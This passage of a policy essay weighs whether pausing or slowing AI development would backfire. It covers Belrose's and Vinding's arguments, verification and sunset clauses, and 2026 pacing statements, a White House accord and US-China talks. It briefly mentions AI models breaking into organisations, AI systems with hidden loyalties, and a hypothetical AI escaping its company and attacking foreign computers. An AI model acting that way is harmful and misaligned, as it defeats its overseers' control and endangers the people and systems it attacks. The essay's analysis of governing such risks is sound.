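The slowdown made the world more dangerous, even though it made the careful developer's own AI safer. It would have reduced the danger only if that developer's chance of finishing first had stayed above about 43%.

The result also changes if the careless developer benefits from the extra safety work. If published research cut that developer's risk from 40% to 30%, the overall risk would be 22.5%, lower than at the start. A company that slows down can do more good by sharing what it learns about safety, as long as its rivals use it.

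One argument against a pause in Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought*, an essay about a 2023 debate over pausing AI, is that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey it. By the same argument, if the United States paused and China didn't, China would catch up while the United States made no progress.

Tomasik was less worried about a slowdown by the United States alone. He argued that the United States tends to set the pace in military technology, so other countries would feel less pressure to keep up if it slowed down. He also noted that most civilian technology spreads across borders. If Chinese companies build on published American research, an American slowdown would slow them too. These arguments are less convincing when developers keep their methods secret, or when another country is close enough to take the lead.

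In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argues that governments are unlikely ever to agree on a worldwide pause, because each would gain so much by refusing to sign or by cheating. She expects a more limited pause to push research into countries with looser rules. Illegal labs could use computers abroad, and the least cautious researchers could work remotely for foreign companies. She also expects governments outside the pause to invest heavily to get ahead while it lasts.

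Attempts to stop them could lead to war. Belrose quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an advocate of halting AI development, who wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that violates a moratorium. If a failed agreement led to fighting between nuclear powers, L could be enormous under almost every value system.

Belrose also fears a sudden jump in AI capabilities when a pause ends. At the time, the computing power that a given sum could buy was doubling about every two and a half years. If that continued through a ten-year pause, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power when the pause ended, and companies could use it all at once. Researchers would then have little time to notice and correct mistakes. But at the same rate, the increase after a one-year pause would be only about 32%. The argument is therefore a good reason to keep pauses short or end them gradually,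 but a much weaker objection to short pauses.

Finally, she argues that safety researchers learn by testing real systems, so a pause would leave them with nothing new to learn from. She was writing when GPT-4 was among the most advanced models, and found it hard to imagine how it could be much better aligned. This is much less convincing now, because the models that broke into real organisations in 2026 give researchers plenty of dangerous behaviour to study without building anything stronger. She may still be right that methods that work on today's systems could fail on more powerful ones, and that researchers can't find this out until those systems exist.

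In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding considers it highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would be beneficial overall, and he thinks this is true for "virtually all impartial value systems". He doesn't oppose campaigning for a pause, but thinks other work would probably do more to reduce suffering. He presents his doubts about a pause as his own judgement and refers readers to Belrose for the case against one, so they add little independent evidence about whether a pause would backfire.

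His point that humans in control of AI could also cause terrible suffering is more useful here because it affects G. He cites Tomasik's estimate of only a 52% chance that AI under human control would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI. For someone who accepts that estimate and cares only about suffering, a pause that only kept humans in control would have a very uncertain benefit, so even a modest risk of failure could outweigh it. Someone who wants humanity to survive would give the same pause a much larger G.

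### How to make failure less likely and less costly

Verification makes success more likely, because developers who can confirm that their rivals have slowed down don't have to take it on trust or race to avoid falling behind. An agreement could let each side speed up again as soon as inspectors found a violation. If inspectors usually found cheating within a month, and a month's lead wasn't decisive, careful developers would risk little by signing.

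Hardware is easier to inspect than software because the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Governments could begin by counting chips and checking how their owners use them. Belrose points out that this would become harder as chips got cheaper and smaller, so inspection may work best in the next few years.

Sharing power makes the agreement harder to abuse, but may also make it harder to enforce. Suppose five governments jointly control an inspection body, and each has a 20% chance of being led by someone who would misuse it. If one government ran the body alone, the chance of misuse would be 20%. If every decision needs three of the five votes, misuse requires at least three bad governments, and the chance of that is about 6%. If decisions must be unanimous, the chance of misuse falls to 0.03%, but there is a 67%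 chance that at least one bad government can block every inspection.

These figures hold only if the five governments go wrong independently, but a technology that helped one leader seize power might help the others too. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers share their most powerful capabilities with several independent bodies, and that outsiders check AI systems for secret loyalties. An international agreement that required both would be less likely to produce the takeover its critics fear.

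A *sunset clause* makes an agreement expire on a set date unless its members renew it. This limits the damage from a bad agreement and protects people who need medical advances soon from an endless pause. Temporary restraint has worked in biology. In 1974, scientists voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then resumed them soon afterwards under safety guidelines. In 2014, the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, then lifted the pause three years later.

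Other bans have no end date. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that over 50,000 people had signed the call. These conditions would give the public a say that it lacks in a race. But the ban would continue by default, so it could become permanent if scientists never agreed. With a sunset clause, supporters would have to make the case for the ban again each time it was due to expire.

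Expiry dates have drawbacks too. Companies could stockpile chips and resume the race the day the agreement ended, which would produce the sudden jump that Belrose describes. Gradually raising the limits would reduce this danger. An expiry date also can't restrain rulers strong enough to ignore it, so it offers better protection against an agreement that people come to regret than against a coup.

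### What had the attempts of 2026 achieved by October?

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Zvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

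The statement doesn't bind anyone to slow down. Outsiders can check whether the government pays for the research, but they learn nothing new about what the companies are doing. So little is lost if the attempt fails. If it succeeds, governments will have better ways to verify a later agreement, which would make that agreement more likely to succeed. The main risk is that one government might control the tools and use them only against its rivals.

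The signers are a narrow group. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day has 1,134 signatures, all from employees of frontier AI companies and 267 of them anonymous. The number had risen to 1,324 when Simon Willison wrote about it a few days later. The signers may hold many different moral views, but most have well-paid jobs in AI, and people whose jobs AI might replace were not part of the group.

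Some signers also want their own side to stay ahead. Willison reports that Amodei had recently warned about authoritarian governments building more powerful AI than the United States. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that an American plan to control the pace of AI would also protect an American lead.

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slower pace and went further than the statement. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that countries cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but that doesn't commit his company to anything. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied a few days later that an industry-wide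 slowdown wasn't necessary, ETV Bharat reported.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI made the promise about evaluators, and either could withdraw it, as Anthropic did with its earlier promise to pause. But evaluators inside a company could check much more than outsiders can, including which tests the company skipped and whether a new system has hidden loyalties. Their value depends on whether they can see the most advanced systems and publish bad news without the company's permission. Evaluators needn't delay development much, so the two companies risk little by going first.

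Evaluators can report only on the dangers they look for. If their task is to test whether an AI obeys its developer, they may report no problem with a system that obediently makes factory farms more efficient. Companies that choose their own evaluators also decide, in effect, whose concerns they investigate.

On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

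The accord includes more of the leading American companies than the evaluator pledges do, but commits them to less. The public can check whether a company has appointed an auditor, but the appointment doesn't show whether the auditor is independent or has found anything. Trump also vowed that day never to "stifle" AI, so the accord may encourage more careful development but does nothing to limit a race. It represents one government and six companies. Other countries had no vote on it, and the American public had a say only through the president they had elected.

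Trump also promised to appoint someone to oversee the accord, and Gizmodo reported that on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force". Oversight by one official the president chooses could make companies more careful, but it could also give the president more influence over the most powerful AI systems. That is a reason to involve Congress, the courts and independent auditors as well.

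The United States and China have taken a smaller step, but their rivalry matters most. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the US government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. In its statement, the Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune.

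Neither country has agreed to slow down or admit inspectors. Each can check whether the other's officials attend the talks and answer when there is an incident, but it cannot check what happens in the other's data centres. The two governments represent less than a quarter of the world's people, and neither is likely to argue for groups that its own policies neglect.

An incident channel could still be valuable. If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, a quick explanation through it might prevent the Chinese government from treating the attack as an act of war. That outcome would be better according to almost every value system, and the channel gives nobody new power over others.

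A joint slowdown is much further away. Soon after the summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. If the talks eventually led to inspections of data centres in both countries, careful developers in either country could slow down with less fear of losing to careless ones in the other.
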